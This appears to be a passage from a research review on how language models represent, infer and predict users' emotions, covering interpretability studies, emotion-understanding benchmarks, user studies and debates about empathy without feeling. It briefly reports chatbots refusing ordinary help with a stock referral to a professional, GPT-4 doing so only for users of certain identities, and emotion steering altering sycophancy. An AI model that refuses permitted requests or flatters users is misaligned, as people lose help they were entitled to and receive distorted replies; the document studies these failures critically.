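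Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to find directions that are good for both purposes. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user in a conversation, including education, intent and trust in AI. They then compressed the model's activations into a list of 128 numbers and inserted a version of it into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers therefore summarise the model's beliefs about the user, which may be wrong.

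In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with this summary flipped 78% of the model's answers about the target attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random push. The edits were not very precise, since they also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. In Qwen3-8B, random pushes alone flipped 27% of answers, so a steering result can be misleading without that comparison. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the intent the model attributes to a user can change whether it refuses the same request.

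They trained some probes on messages in which the user explicitly cues an attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on other messages of that type but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. A near-perfect score may therefore mean only that the test resembled the training data. This matters for emotion research because much of it uses text that language models wrote on request.

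### Appraisals inside the model

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how models infer emotions from short descriptions of events. The people who wrote the descriptions had reported what they felt and rated their appraisals of the event, such as how pleasant it was and whether they or someone else had caused it. The researchers asked ten open models to name the emotion and kept only the cases in which the model agreed with the writer. The study therefore examines how models reach the right answer but doesn't measure how often they do.

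In all ten models, probes for emotion improved through the early layers and levelled off around the middle, by layer 10 of 16 in the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers also tried patching, which meant copying activations from a description of one emotion into the model's processing of another, at the last token before its answer. When they patched the output of the attention units, which bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation at the current one, the answer switched to the first emotion only if the patch was in the middle layers. These layers were also where Llama 3.2 1B's attention focused on the emotionally important words. The final layers mattered most for a grammatical task, so the middle layers aren't the most important for every task.

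Tak and colleagues then tested whether appraisals affect the emotion the model infers. They found a direction for each appraisal, removed the part it shared with the other appraisals, and added the remainder at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. The model's answers changed as appraisal theory predicts. Pushing towards "someone else caused this" made the model answer "anger" more often, and pushing away from it produced more "guilt". Pushing towards pleasantness produced more joy and pride.

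The model may appraise an event first and derive the emotion from the appraisal, but Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the two may only be correlated, or that the emotion may influence the appraisal. In the early and middle layers, appraisal directions point partly towards the emotions that go with them, so pushing the model towards "someone else caused this" may also push it directly towards "anger".

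### Emotion directions in Claude

The most detailed study so far is by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "smug". For each one, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion *e* is

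*v*ₑ = *ā*ₑ − *ā*

where *ā*ₑ is the average activation over the stories about *e* and *ā* is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main ways in which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues.

They then tried the directions on messages that imply an emotion without naming it. One user wrote, "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together," and didn't know what to do with the dog's things. The "sad" direction was active just before Claude's reply, as expected. But the "loving" direction was also active there, as it was for all twelve test messages, including those about a break-in and a stolen promotion. The researchers suggest that this reflects Claude's tendency to respond with care. If so, activity at that point may reflect the coming reply as well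 as the user's emotion.

Much of this seems to come from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same directions to the model before and after its training as an assistant. The two sets of readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This fits the idea that a model learns about emotions because doing so helps it predict what people will write.

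#### The Tylenol example

A direction for fear might respond only to frightening words. To rule this out, the researchers wrote messages in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the reply and the "calm" direction became less active, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research.

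In a second version, the user is cheerful. They "feel really great", all their pain is gone, and they would like help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared messages that mentioned a dose of 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which can kill. The early layers showed no systematic difference between the two messages. In the later layers, which combine the number with its context, the "terrified" direction was more active for the higher dose. This difference was already present while the model processed the user's message, and it was largest just before the reply.

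The "terrified" direction is active even though the user is pleased and nobody in the conversation has expressed fear, so it is tracking danger to the user rather than the user's feelings. A conventional emotion classifier would correctly label the message "happy", but a chatbot that relied on that label might congratulate someone who needs hospital treatment. A model of the listener has to cover more than mood, since the most important fact about this user is one they don't know. The example isn't evidence that Claude predicts how its words will affect the user, though, because the danger comes from the tablets and not from anything Claude might say.

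### Whose emotion is it?

To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, an excited user has put their entire retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers measured the emotion directions at the end of the user's message and again just before Claude's reply, and the two sets of readings were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.11). They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the directions there. These readings correlated more strongly with those just before the reply (*r* = 0.87) than with those from the user's message (*r* = 0.59).

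So by the time Claude starts to write, the emotion directions mostly reflect the tone it is about to use. That isn't very surprising, because the model uses the activations at that point to choose the reply's first word. The exact figures come from only eight messages and could easily change. Even so, a researcher who reads "sad" just before a reply can't assume that the sadness is the user's.

To find where the model represents the user's emotion while it is replying, the researchers had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They looked for each party's emotion during each party's turn, which gave them four sets of directions. The direction for the person's anger while the person speaks was very similar to the direction for the AI's anger while the AI speaks. The direction for the person's anger during the AI's turn also resembled the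 one for the AI's anger during the person's turn. The model thus has one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party.

The two sets are nearly orthogonal, so a change along one hardly affects the reading along the other. The model can therefore represent that the speaker sounds calm and that the other person is furious at the same time, without mixing them up.

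The researchers found much the same directions when they replaced the two parties with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set of directions is specific to users or to Claude. Claude seems to represent a user's emotions in the same general way as those of any two people talking in a story, although it may also have special representations of users that these methods missed.

#### A hint of a reaction

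The "other speaker" directions seem to include more than the other person's emotion. The researchers compared each one with all the "present speaker" directions to see which of the present speaker's emotions it most resembled.

| Emotion of the other speaker | Closest emotions of the present speaker |
|---|---|
| Angry | sorry, guilty, docile |
| Afraid | valiant, paranoid, vigilant |
| Proud | amazed, surprised, thankful |
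| Nervous | impatient, grumpy, irritated |

Most of these look like reactions, because people often apologise to someone who is angry and try to protect someone who is afraid. The row for "nervous" is less encouraging, because an irritated reply could make a nervous person worse. The resemblances are modest, with cosine similarities of about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

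Steering gave similar results. The researchers greeted Claude with "Hi, Claude" and pushed its activations along one of the directions while it answered. With the "present speaker" version of "afraid", Claude wrote as if it were frightened and begged for help. With the "other speaker" version, it told the user they were safe. With the "other speaker" version of "angry", it apologized. These replies are the best evidence here that a model's representation of the listener's emotion can shape what it says. However, the steering was crude, and some replies made little sense, such as when the "other speaker" version of "surprised" led Claude to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

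The researchers also found signs that the model balances emotional intensity between speakers. Directions for high-energy emotions in one speaker tended to resemble directions for low-energy emotions in the other (*r* = −0.47), as when someone speaks quietly to a person who is panicking. They found no such pattern for how pleasant the emotions were. Claude wrote the dialogues itself, so these relationships may partly reflect its writing habits. Those habits still matter because they probably affect how it answers users.

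Steering with the emotion directions changes other behaviour too, including how sycophantic Claude is. Sofroniew and colleagues call the behaviour patterns these directions drive "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model feels anything.

### Does the model keep track of one person's mood?

Someone whose dog died in the morning is probably still sad at lunch, even while asking for a recipe. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would show a person's lasting emotion throughout a conversation, whatever the subject, but didn't find one.

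Researchers generated dialogues in which a speaker shows an emotion, hides it, or talks about something unrelated, and trained one probe to identify the speaker's emotion in all of them. The probe seemed to work at first. On dialogues not used in training, it was right in 39% of cases when the speaker discussed a neutral topic and in 71% to 83% of cases in the other conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

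The researchers also looked for directions that represent hidden emotions, using dialogues such as one in which an employee is privately desperate after missing a promotion but stays calm with a colleague. Unexpectedly, the resulting directions were most active when someone denied an emotion that the situation implied, for example by insisting that they weren't angry. In one test, a character called David had just lost his grandmother. Without steering, he said that he felt lost without her. When the researchers steered towards hidden sadness, he said, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." The directions represented something closer to the act of concealing an emotion, which the researchers call "emotion deflection", than to the concealed emotion itself. A probe may detect something other than what its designer was looking for, and the researchers could tell only because they checked what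 activated the directions and how steering with them changed the dialogue.

The model may still track how people feel, even though the researchers didn't find a lasting state. They suggest that a person's emotion may be represented in a way that simple probes can't detect, or that the model retrieves it through attention when it becomes relevant. In an experiment that supports the second possibility, they described two people with different emotions and then referred back to one of them, for example as "her". In the later layers, the representation of that person's emotion became active again at that reference, while the other person's stayed low.

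Similarly, a person can recall a friend's bereavement without keeping it in mind all day. A probe's failure to detect sadness while a model writes a recipe is weak evidence about whether the model will be tactful when the dog comes up again.

### What happens to the emotion in the reply

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) traced emotions from the user's message into the reply in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used ten of the emotions in the EmpatheticDialogues collection.

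They first trained probes on 320 descriptions of situations for each emotion and tested them on another 80. The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, classified 63.6% of the new descriptions correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier based on word counts. Most of the probe's accuracy was therefore achievable from vocabulary alone, and the model's processing accounts for about nine points. The probe separated "lonely" from "furious" almost perfectly, but it was no better than word counts at separating "afraid" from "terrified".

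The researchers next measured attention while the model replied to 200 messages. Emotion-related tokens in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention as the other tokens. This suggests that the model draws on the emotional parts of a message as it writes, but it is a rather weak test because the other tokens include words like "the" and "my", which may get little attention in any task. A comparison with other informative words, such as names and places, would be more convincing. Attention also shows only where a model takes information from, not how that information affects the reply.

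Their third result is the hardest to interpret. They measured how closely the user's message and the reply each aligned with the direction of the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity was 0.239 for messages and 0.125 for replies, and similarity fell from message to reply in 77% of cases. The change varied a lot between emotions.

| User's emotion | Fall in similarity from message to reply |
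|---|---|
| Furious | 0.269 |
| Angry | 0.229 |
| Devastated | 0.166 |
| Sad | 0.085 |
| Hopeful | 0.017 |
| Grateful | −0.070 (a rise) |

Empathy doesn't require returning the user's emotion. A reply to a furious person is often better if it isn't furious, though a good reply to a grateful person may well sound grateful or glad. The table is roughly what one would expect from a tactful listener. Bollepally and colleagues consider this explanation and a less flattering one, that developers have trained the model to prefer positive or neutral language. The researchers may also have contributed to the pattern by telling the model that it was a medical assistant and asking for only one or two sentences.

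The findings on Claude suggest that the fall in similarity may not mean the model stopped representing the user's emotion. The descriptions that Bollepally and colleagues used to define each direction are mostly people's accounts of their own experiences, so the directions probably resemble Claude's "present speaker" set. During a reply, the user is the *other* speaker. If a model had one direction for the speaker's anger and another, at right angles to it, for the listener's, the two readings might be 0.9 and 0.1 while a user rants, then 0.1 and 0.9 while the model calmly replies. A researcher who measured only the first would see the anger nearly vanish, although the model still represented it just as strongly. Nobody has shown that Llama-3.2-3B works like this, but the fall in similarity can't rule it out. The researchers also ran the finished reply through the model without the user's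 message, so their measurements describe how the reply reads, not what the model represented while writing it.

Some of the labels are doubtful as well. One user labelled "furious" writes only, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday." Another, labelled "grateful", says their car broke down on the way to work. The rest of each conversation may explain the emotion, but the model saw only the opening message. A cheerful answer about the cake would count as a loss of fury, even though the model had no way to detect the fury.

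To find out whether the fall is a good or a bad sign, Bollepally and colleagues recommend asking people to judge the replies and measuring whether replies written by people show the same fall. If good human listeners show a similar pattern, there is little reason to want a model to do anything else.

### Does anything inside a model predict the effect of a reply?

None of these studies tests effect prediction directly. The "other speaker" directions come closest, because they seem to include a reaction. On the chatbot's turn, however, that is the chatbot's reaction to what the user already feels. Effect prediction concerns what the user will feel next in response to the chatbot's words.

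The same directions might still be involved. They apply to any pair of speakers, so on the user's turn the "other speaker" is the chatbot. A direction that represents the chatbot as irritated might then include how a user would react to irritation. The steering experiment didn't test this because it covered only the chatbot's turn.

There is some reason to expect models to contain predictions of this kind, since pretraining gives them many examples of how people react to replies. The readings just before Claude's reply are a good guide to the emotion of that reply, so the readings just before a user's turn might similarly indicate the user's emotion. But a model could use such a prediction to choose its words only if the prediction formed before the reply was complete.

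A good test would start with many people in similar situations, such as people whose dog has just died. Researchers would assign them different replies at random, because each person can react to only one, and ask how they felt afterwards. They would then train a probe to predict those feelings from the model's activations partway through each reply. If the probe predicted them better than a classifier that saw only the owner's message and the reply so far, the researchers could steer the model towards "this will hurt" while it was writing. If the model then softened its wording while its representation of the owner's current mood stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that it uses a prediction of how its words will affect the listener.

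## How accurately do language models predict what people feel?

Language models score higher than people on many tests of emotional understanding. They are much less accurate when the right answer is what a particular person reports feeling, although people do badly at that too. There is little evidence on whether models can predict how someone will feel after a reply, and the results so far are weak.

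### How accurate are people?

The psychologist William Ickes developed empathic accuracy, the best-known measure of how well people infer what others think and feel. In a typical experiment, he secretly filmed two people chatting in a waiting room. Each of them then watched the recording and wrote down what they had thought and felt at various moments, and what they believed the other person had thought and felt. Independent raters compared each guess with the other person's own report and scored it, for example with 0 points if the two were different, 1 if they were similar and 2 if they were essentially the same. Someone who earned 6 of a possible 20 points would have an accuracy of 30%.

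The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* puts people's typical empathic accuracy scores at 25% to 35%. People are also poor judges of their own accuracy, and couples tend to get worse at reading each other over a long marriage.

Accuracy depends on both the reader and how clearly the other person expresses their feelings. Zaki et al. (2008) found that people who described themselves as prone to sharing others' emotions were more accurate than other people only when the person they were watching was expressive. Similarly, a six-word message about a dog's death may give even a capable chatbot little evidence of what the writer feels.

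In experiments like Ickes's, people seem to get most of their information from words, which may be promising for a system that sees only text. However, Zaki et al. (2009) point out that these experiments may overstate the importance of words, because both the reports and the guesses were written descriptions.

### Whose answer counts as correct?

Researchers score a language model's predictions against an answer key. Some use the person's own report of what they felt, as Ickes did. Others use answers that experts chose or that follow from a theory, and many use the opinions of people who read the same text. A model can agree closely with other readers and still be wrong about the writer, because the readers may all have made the same mistake.

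In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash rated nine kinds of emotion in 450 utterances from therapy sessions. Its ratings agreed well with those of six trained lay raters (an average of 0.743 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) also reports close agreement with human raters. These results suggest that a model could replace a panel of human raters, but both could have missed anger that a client was hiding.

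Experts don't necessarily judge a person's feelings better than other observers do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), people who had sought support rated how understood and cared for they felt. Their ratings agreed weakly with crowdworkers' ratings (a median kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and even less with trained experts' ratings (0.11).

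*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions writers reported expressing in their own posts with those that other people and language models identified. 123 social media users in the United States uploaded 729 of their posts and selected the emotions each one expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Three people of the same age group, gender and race as the writer then labelled each post, as did three people who differed from the writer in at least two of these ways. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

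For an emotion such as sadness, precision is the share of posts the labeller marked "sad" that their authors also marked "sad". Recall is the share of posts their authors marked "sad" that the labeller also marked "sad". F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table gives averages over all the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
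| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models did best overall, but only because they caught more of the emotions that authors had selected. When they named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than people similar to the author. Those people also matched or beat the models on grief and sadness, the emotions that matter most in the dog example.

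The labels people gave their own posts are also imperfect evidence of what they felt. Li and colleagues asked them which emotions a post *expressed*, up to a year after they had written it. Someone who posted a cheerful holiday photo on a miserable day might reasonably have chosen "joy". The models in this study are about two years old, and newer ones may do better, but no reader can identify a feeling that left no trace in the post.

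### Emotional-intelligence tests

Models look much better on standardised tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports results from six models, including DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of ChatGPT, on five such tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test, and the researchers tried these and the originals on 467 people.

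In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) ran four tests on models available in the second half of 2024 and compared the results with published human scores.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Best model result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding | chooses the emotion that a situation would cause | 80% (GPT-4o) | 71% (psychology students) |
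| Seeing Emotions in the Eyes | names the emotion in a photograph | 83% (GPT-4o) | 67% (master's students) |
| Strange Stories | explains what a character meant or believed | 4 out of 4 (three models) | 2.5 out of 4 (eight-year-olds) |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | rates its own emotional reactions | 14 (GPT-4o) | about 45 (psychology students) |

Williams and Rosman's results are more mixed than their conclusion that large models consistently outperform people at cognitive empathy. On the first test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, about the same as the students, and Copilot scored only 59%. On the photographs, GPT-4o's lead over the students wasn't statistically significant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness 6% of the time.

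A high score on the first test shows that a model knows which emotions usually follow from which situations. The test's designers based its answers on appraisal theory, so a model that has absorbed the theory from its training text has a good chance of choosing the expected answer. This knowledge is useful, and many people apparently lack some of it. But the character in a test question has only the feelings the designers assigned. If a question described someone whose old dog had just died, the correct answer would be "sadness", even though a real owner might mostly feel relieved.

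Some tests don't measure accuracy. The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale asks test-takers how they and another person would feel in various scenes. It gives more points for more specific and varied descriptions of emotion, which favors fluent writers with large vocabularies. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 scored 97 on this scale, while the averages for French men and women were 56 and 59.

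### Why a questionnaire about feelings means little

On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, people describe themselves by rating how often statements such as "It upsets me to see someone being treated disrespectfully" apply to them. Williams and Rosman told the models to answer as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, far below the students' average of about 45. Williams and Rosman interpret this as evidence of low affective empathy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, combines their study with another questionnaire study and tentatively suggests that models are stronger in cognitive than in affective empathy.

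Such questionnaires are only a rough guide even when people fill them in. Sunahara (2022) stresses the difference between how empathic people think they are and how well they do when tested, and notes that the two can relate differently to how people get on with each other. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model playing someone in trouble. They reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it.

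A person who answers the questionnaire can remember being upset when a colleague was humiliated. A language model gives the answer its training made likely, whether or not it has anything like that feeling to report, so its score mostly reflects how it has learned to describe itself. Developers often train assistants to deny having feelings, which would lower the score. Training a model to claim strong feelings would raise the score without making the model any better or worse at comforting anyone.

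Five of the eleven models scored exactly 0, which is strange even as a self-description. Eight of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe a lack of empathy and are scored in reverse, so answering "never" to everything would give 32 out of 64. To get 0, a model would have to claim constant indifference and deny every kind of concern. It seems more likely that these models declined to answer or gave answers the researchers couldn't score.

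### Stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and intend. The Strange Stories test measures this ability by asking the test-taker to explain misunderstandings, white lies, attempts at persuasion and double bluffs, in which someone tells the truth because they expect not to be believed. Williams and Rosman found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got perfect scores. They compared the models only with children, however, so the result doesn't show that the models understand these stories better than adults do.

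Another kind of test uses a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Suppose Tom doesn't know that Maria's dog died that morning, and tells her that people make too much fuss about their pets. The test-taker has to recognise both that Tom didn't know and that Maria was hurt. This test is closer to what a chatbot needs than the Sally–Anne test, because it involves the effect of words on a listener.

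Psychologists have used such stories for decades, so models have probably seen many of them, with the answers, during training. Researchers can check for memorisation by changing a detail that reverses the answer. If Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble to the box, Sally will look in the box. A model that answers "basket" has given the standard answer and missed the change. The standard stories also can't distinguish between models that get perfect scores. If a 2026 model gets full marks on Strange Stories, as GPT-4o did, the result won't show whether it understands people better.

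### What real users reported

*SENSE-7* collected empathy ratings from the people in the conversations. For about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company talked to a chatbot whenever they wanted help, producing 695 conversations. Each person used one of four systems, all now outdated: GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be empathic, Llama 2, or a version of GPT-3.5 that kept track of what the user wanted. After each conversation, users rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" for empathy overall and for seven aspects of it, such as whether the chatbot understood their feelings or remembered what they had told it. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant, and did so for more than half of the replies.

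Users differed a lot in how they rated. The system, the topic, the user's mood, age and attitudes, and whether any reply had been poor together explained 29% of the variation in overall ratings. The figure rose to 50% when the analysis also allowed for stable differences between users that these factors didn't capture. Users' gender and their scores on empathy questionnaires made no significant difference, so even a fairly detailed profile missed much of what distinguished one user's ratings from another's.

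Conversations with at least one poor reply got overall ratings more than one standard deviation lower than those without one (*d* = 1.14), and about 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale after adjusting for the other factors. A single bad reply may well spoil a conversation, but this comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The same person gave both ratings within a few minutes, and someone already annoyed may have marked everything down.

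Users' comments explain some of the failures. One person who was worried about making progress on several projects got seven productivity tips. When they replied that this was "a lot of suggestions, and kind of overwhelming", the chatbot apologised and offered three more. Another, who was heartbroken about suing their own sister, got a stock message saying that the chatbot couldn't help and that they should talk to someone who could. The user didn't object to the recommendation but thought it was a terrible way to start. But a user worried about their dog's behaviour felt heard when the chatbot remembered that they sometimes cut walks short. *MATE* (2025), a study of 29 Korean participants talking to GPT-4o, found that the two main failures were formulaic tone and generic validation.

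Other problems would have been hard for any reader to foresee. One user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got advice about adopting a child. The chatbot could have asked what they wanted to adopt. The same user also marked replies down for not including videos, which a chatbot couldn't have inferred they wanted because they had given no sign of it.

### Can models predict how someone will react to a reply?

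In *SENSE-7*, GPT-4o also read 672 of the conversations and estimated how empathic the user had found the chatbot. It chose the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time. Always guessing "very good" would have been right 47% of the time, because most users were satisfied.

GPT-4o was within one level of the user's rating 96% of the time, but always guessing "good" would have been within one level 97% of the time, because 652 of the 672 conversations had an average rating of "neutral", "good" or "very good". GPT-4o's estimates did track the users' ratings to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.37 where a constant guess would have had none, but not closely enough to be much more accurate than a guess that ignored the conversation.

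GPT-4o also had an easier task than a chatbot deciding what to write. It read the whole conversation, including users' complaints about earlier replies, whereas a chatbot has to predict those complaints. GPT-4o was also estimating how users judged the chatbot, which may differ from how the conversation made them feel. For example, a user might find a reply very empathic but feel just as miserable afterwards.

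Huang's comparison of real and simulated users comes closer to testing a forecast, because the simulators had to produce the user's next message. One simulator reacted the same way to a challenge as to an endorsement. But these results are about disagreement, and a reply can hurt a user who does not argue with it.

Researchers can also ask a model to forecast the result of an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different texts. This is a fair test of effect prediction, because random assignment reveals a text's average effect. But a chatbot usually needs to predict a text's effect on one person. Suppose a message about a pet's "long and happy life" raises the mood of 60 grieving owners by 2 points and lowers the mood of 40 others by 1 point. The average effect is (60 × 2 − 40 × 1) / 100 = +0.8. A model that forecast +0.8 would be right about the experiment, but if it predicted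 the same change for every owner, it would get the direction wrong for 40 of them.

*SENSE-7* includes users' ratings of their mood before and after each conversation, so researchers could use data like these for a harder test. They could give a model the conversation up to some point, have it predict the user's later mood, and check whether that prediction is more accurate than one based only on the earlier mood.

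### Do models understand some people less well than others?

*The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of unequal treatment. The researchers sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same few messages from users who claimed 65 different identities. One message asked for advice about physical health problems and expressed worry about how people would treat the user. When the user was "neurotypical", GPT-4 gave a sympathetic answer with six practical steps. When the user was "neurodivergent", "depressed" or "fat", it replied, "I'm unable to provide the help that you need", and suggested talking to a professional. An almost identical message upset the *SENSE-7* user who was suing their sister.

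GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem. It offered similar warmth to gay users and homophobic ones, and advised a self-described xenophobe to look for culturally sensitive care. Using an automatic empathy classifier, Cuadra and colleagues also found that the models were worse than people at interpreting and exploring a user's experience. Both models are now several generations old, and the researchers tried each combination of message, identity and instructions only once per model, so the individual replies are weak evidence about current systems.

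*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which four models had to name the emotion in each of 300 accounts of emotional experiences. The people who wrote the accounts had also reported what they felt, and the researchers hid any emotion word that gave the answer away. They told the models that the user had a particular age, gender and culture, or left some of these out, which gave 315 combinations.

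The models matched the writer's answer only 12% to 18% of the time. This probably understates their accuracy, because they could answer with any word, and "furious" might not have counted as a match for "anger". Malik and colleagues therefore also converted the words into intensities of eight basic emotions, but still found substantial errors.

Changing the persona changed the predictions, even when the account stayed the same. For example, LLaMA-3-70B inferred slightly less anger when told that the user came from a Confucian culture (a drop of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). The human comparison data didn't support this difference. Replies to Confucian personas were also more likely to include words like "filial" and "piety", so some of the attention to culture seems to have come from a stereotype rather than from what the user had written.

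The study shows that models react to demographic labels, but not that the models are less accurate for real people in those groups. For example, a model told that a user was a teenager from a Confucian culture may have been reading an account by a middle-aged European. To measure unequal accuracy, researchers would need to compare the models' errors between groups, using accounts and self-reports from many people in each group.

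Li and colleagues collected roughly this kind of data, although they mainly compared different labellers. People were better at judging what an author felt when the author resembled them in age, gender and race, perhaps because they knew how such people tend to express themselves. Giving the models the author's demographic details, such as "woman, 44 to 59, Black", produced a statistically significant but marginal improvement, so these details evidently added little to what the post already contained.

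### How a good average can hide a bad model of one person

Suppose 100 people write that their dog has died, and 70 of them feel mainly sad, 20 mainly relieved and 10 mainly guilty. A chatbot that always answers "sad" is right about 70 people, which is more than most human readers would get right. But it is wrong about all 30 who feel mainly relieved or guilty, and it would give the same answer if it ignored everything in the messages except the dog's death.

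Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s. In a popular test of empathy, two people met briefly, rated themselves and each other on traits such as self-confidence, and guessed how the other person had rated themselves. The psychologist Lee Cronbach objected that someone could do well by knowing the "generalized other", meaning what people of a certain kind are usually like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that Harvard graduates tend to be self-confident. If the stereotype is true, that person can score well with Harvard graduates without paying attention to the one in front of them. Two people could also get a high score because both tended to tick the middle of every scale.

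Language models are especially likely to benefit from knowledge of how people usually react, because their training text contains so many accounts of it. This knowledge helps with strangers, for whom a typical reaction is often the best available guess. But it can fail badly with the people who most need a chatbot to notice that their reactions aren't typical, such as an owner who feels ashamed of being relieved.

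A better test would therefore compare a model's predictions with a simple baseline based only on the situation. In the dog example, the baseline would score 70%. A model that scored 72% would have learned very little about individual owners, while one that scored 90% would have to be using signs of relief or guilt in what they wrote. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for people whose feelings were unusual, since a model could score 72% and still be wrong about most of them.

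## Can there be empathy without feeling?

Someone could accept that a chatbot predicts a grieving owner's reactions well and still deny that it has any empathy. The argument is short:

1. Empathy requires a feeling that matches the other person's and arises because of it.
2. Present AI systems have no feelings, or none that anyone can confirm.
3. So their predictions, however accurate, aren't empathy.

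If empathy requires feeling and AI systems have no feelings, then they do not empathise. But if they might have feelings that nobody can confirm, it follows only that nobody can confirm whether they empathise.

K. G. and Joseph (2025), in *The compassion illusion*, defend the stronger version. They allow that a chatbot may achieve cognitive empathy but hold that it can identify sadness without feeling sorrow, so users who feel accompanied are mistaking recognition of their feelings for shared feeling. They mostly assume, as many people would, that current systems lack consciousness, but this is the part of the argument that most needs defending.

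### What feeling might be for

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues against empathic AI and explains what feeling contributes to empathy. It describes clinical empathy as imagining what a particular moment means to a patient, guided by emotion. The clinician's own emotional response, which the paper calls resonance, supplies associations and directs attention to what matters to this patient. In one example, a patient says very anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back". A doctor who resonates with the anxiety may realise that the patient is hinting at something and ask about it, while another might ask only how many tablets the patient took.

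Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which patients drop hints like this and reveal more only when the doctor seems attuned to them. Other studies link perceived empathy to how actively cancer patients seek help after a diagnosis, and to trust. Trust predicts whether patients follow their treatment, and they don't follow about half of medical recommendations. According to the paper, these benefits come from the patient's experience of empathy in real time, not from a clinician's skill at predicting behaviour. But the studies measured what patients perceived, so they can't show that doctors who really resonated with patients did better than doctors who only seemed to.

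On this account, a machine can't resonate because it can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply a rule to the real one. That description fit medical software in 2021 better than it fits today's language models, which can change their replies in response to a single word. But the worry still partly applies, because a chatbot that responds as if every bereaved pet owner is sad is applying such a rule.

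Montemayor and colleagues also argue that an AI system could know another's feelings only by analogy, matching a person's expressions to its own internal states. They draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to say that people don't do this. People don't discover that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging, so they have no list of which expressions go with which of their feelings to apply to others. This may be right about people, but a language model doesn't need the analogy either. It learned how grieving people write from their writing, without reference to any grief of its own.

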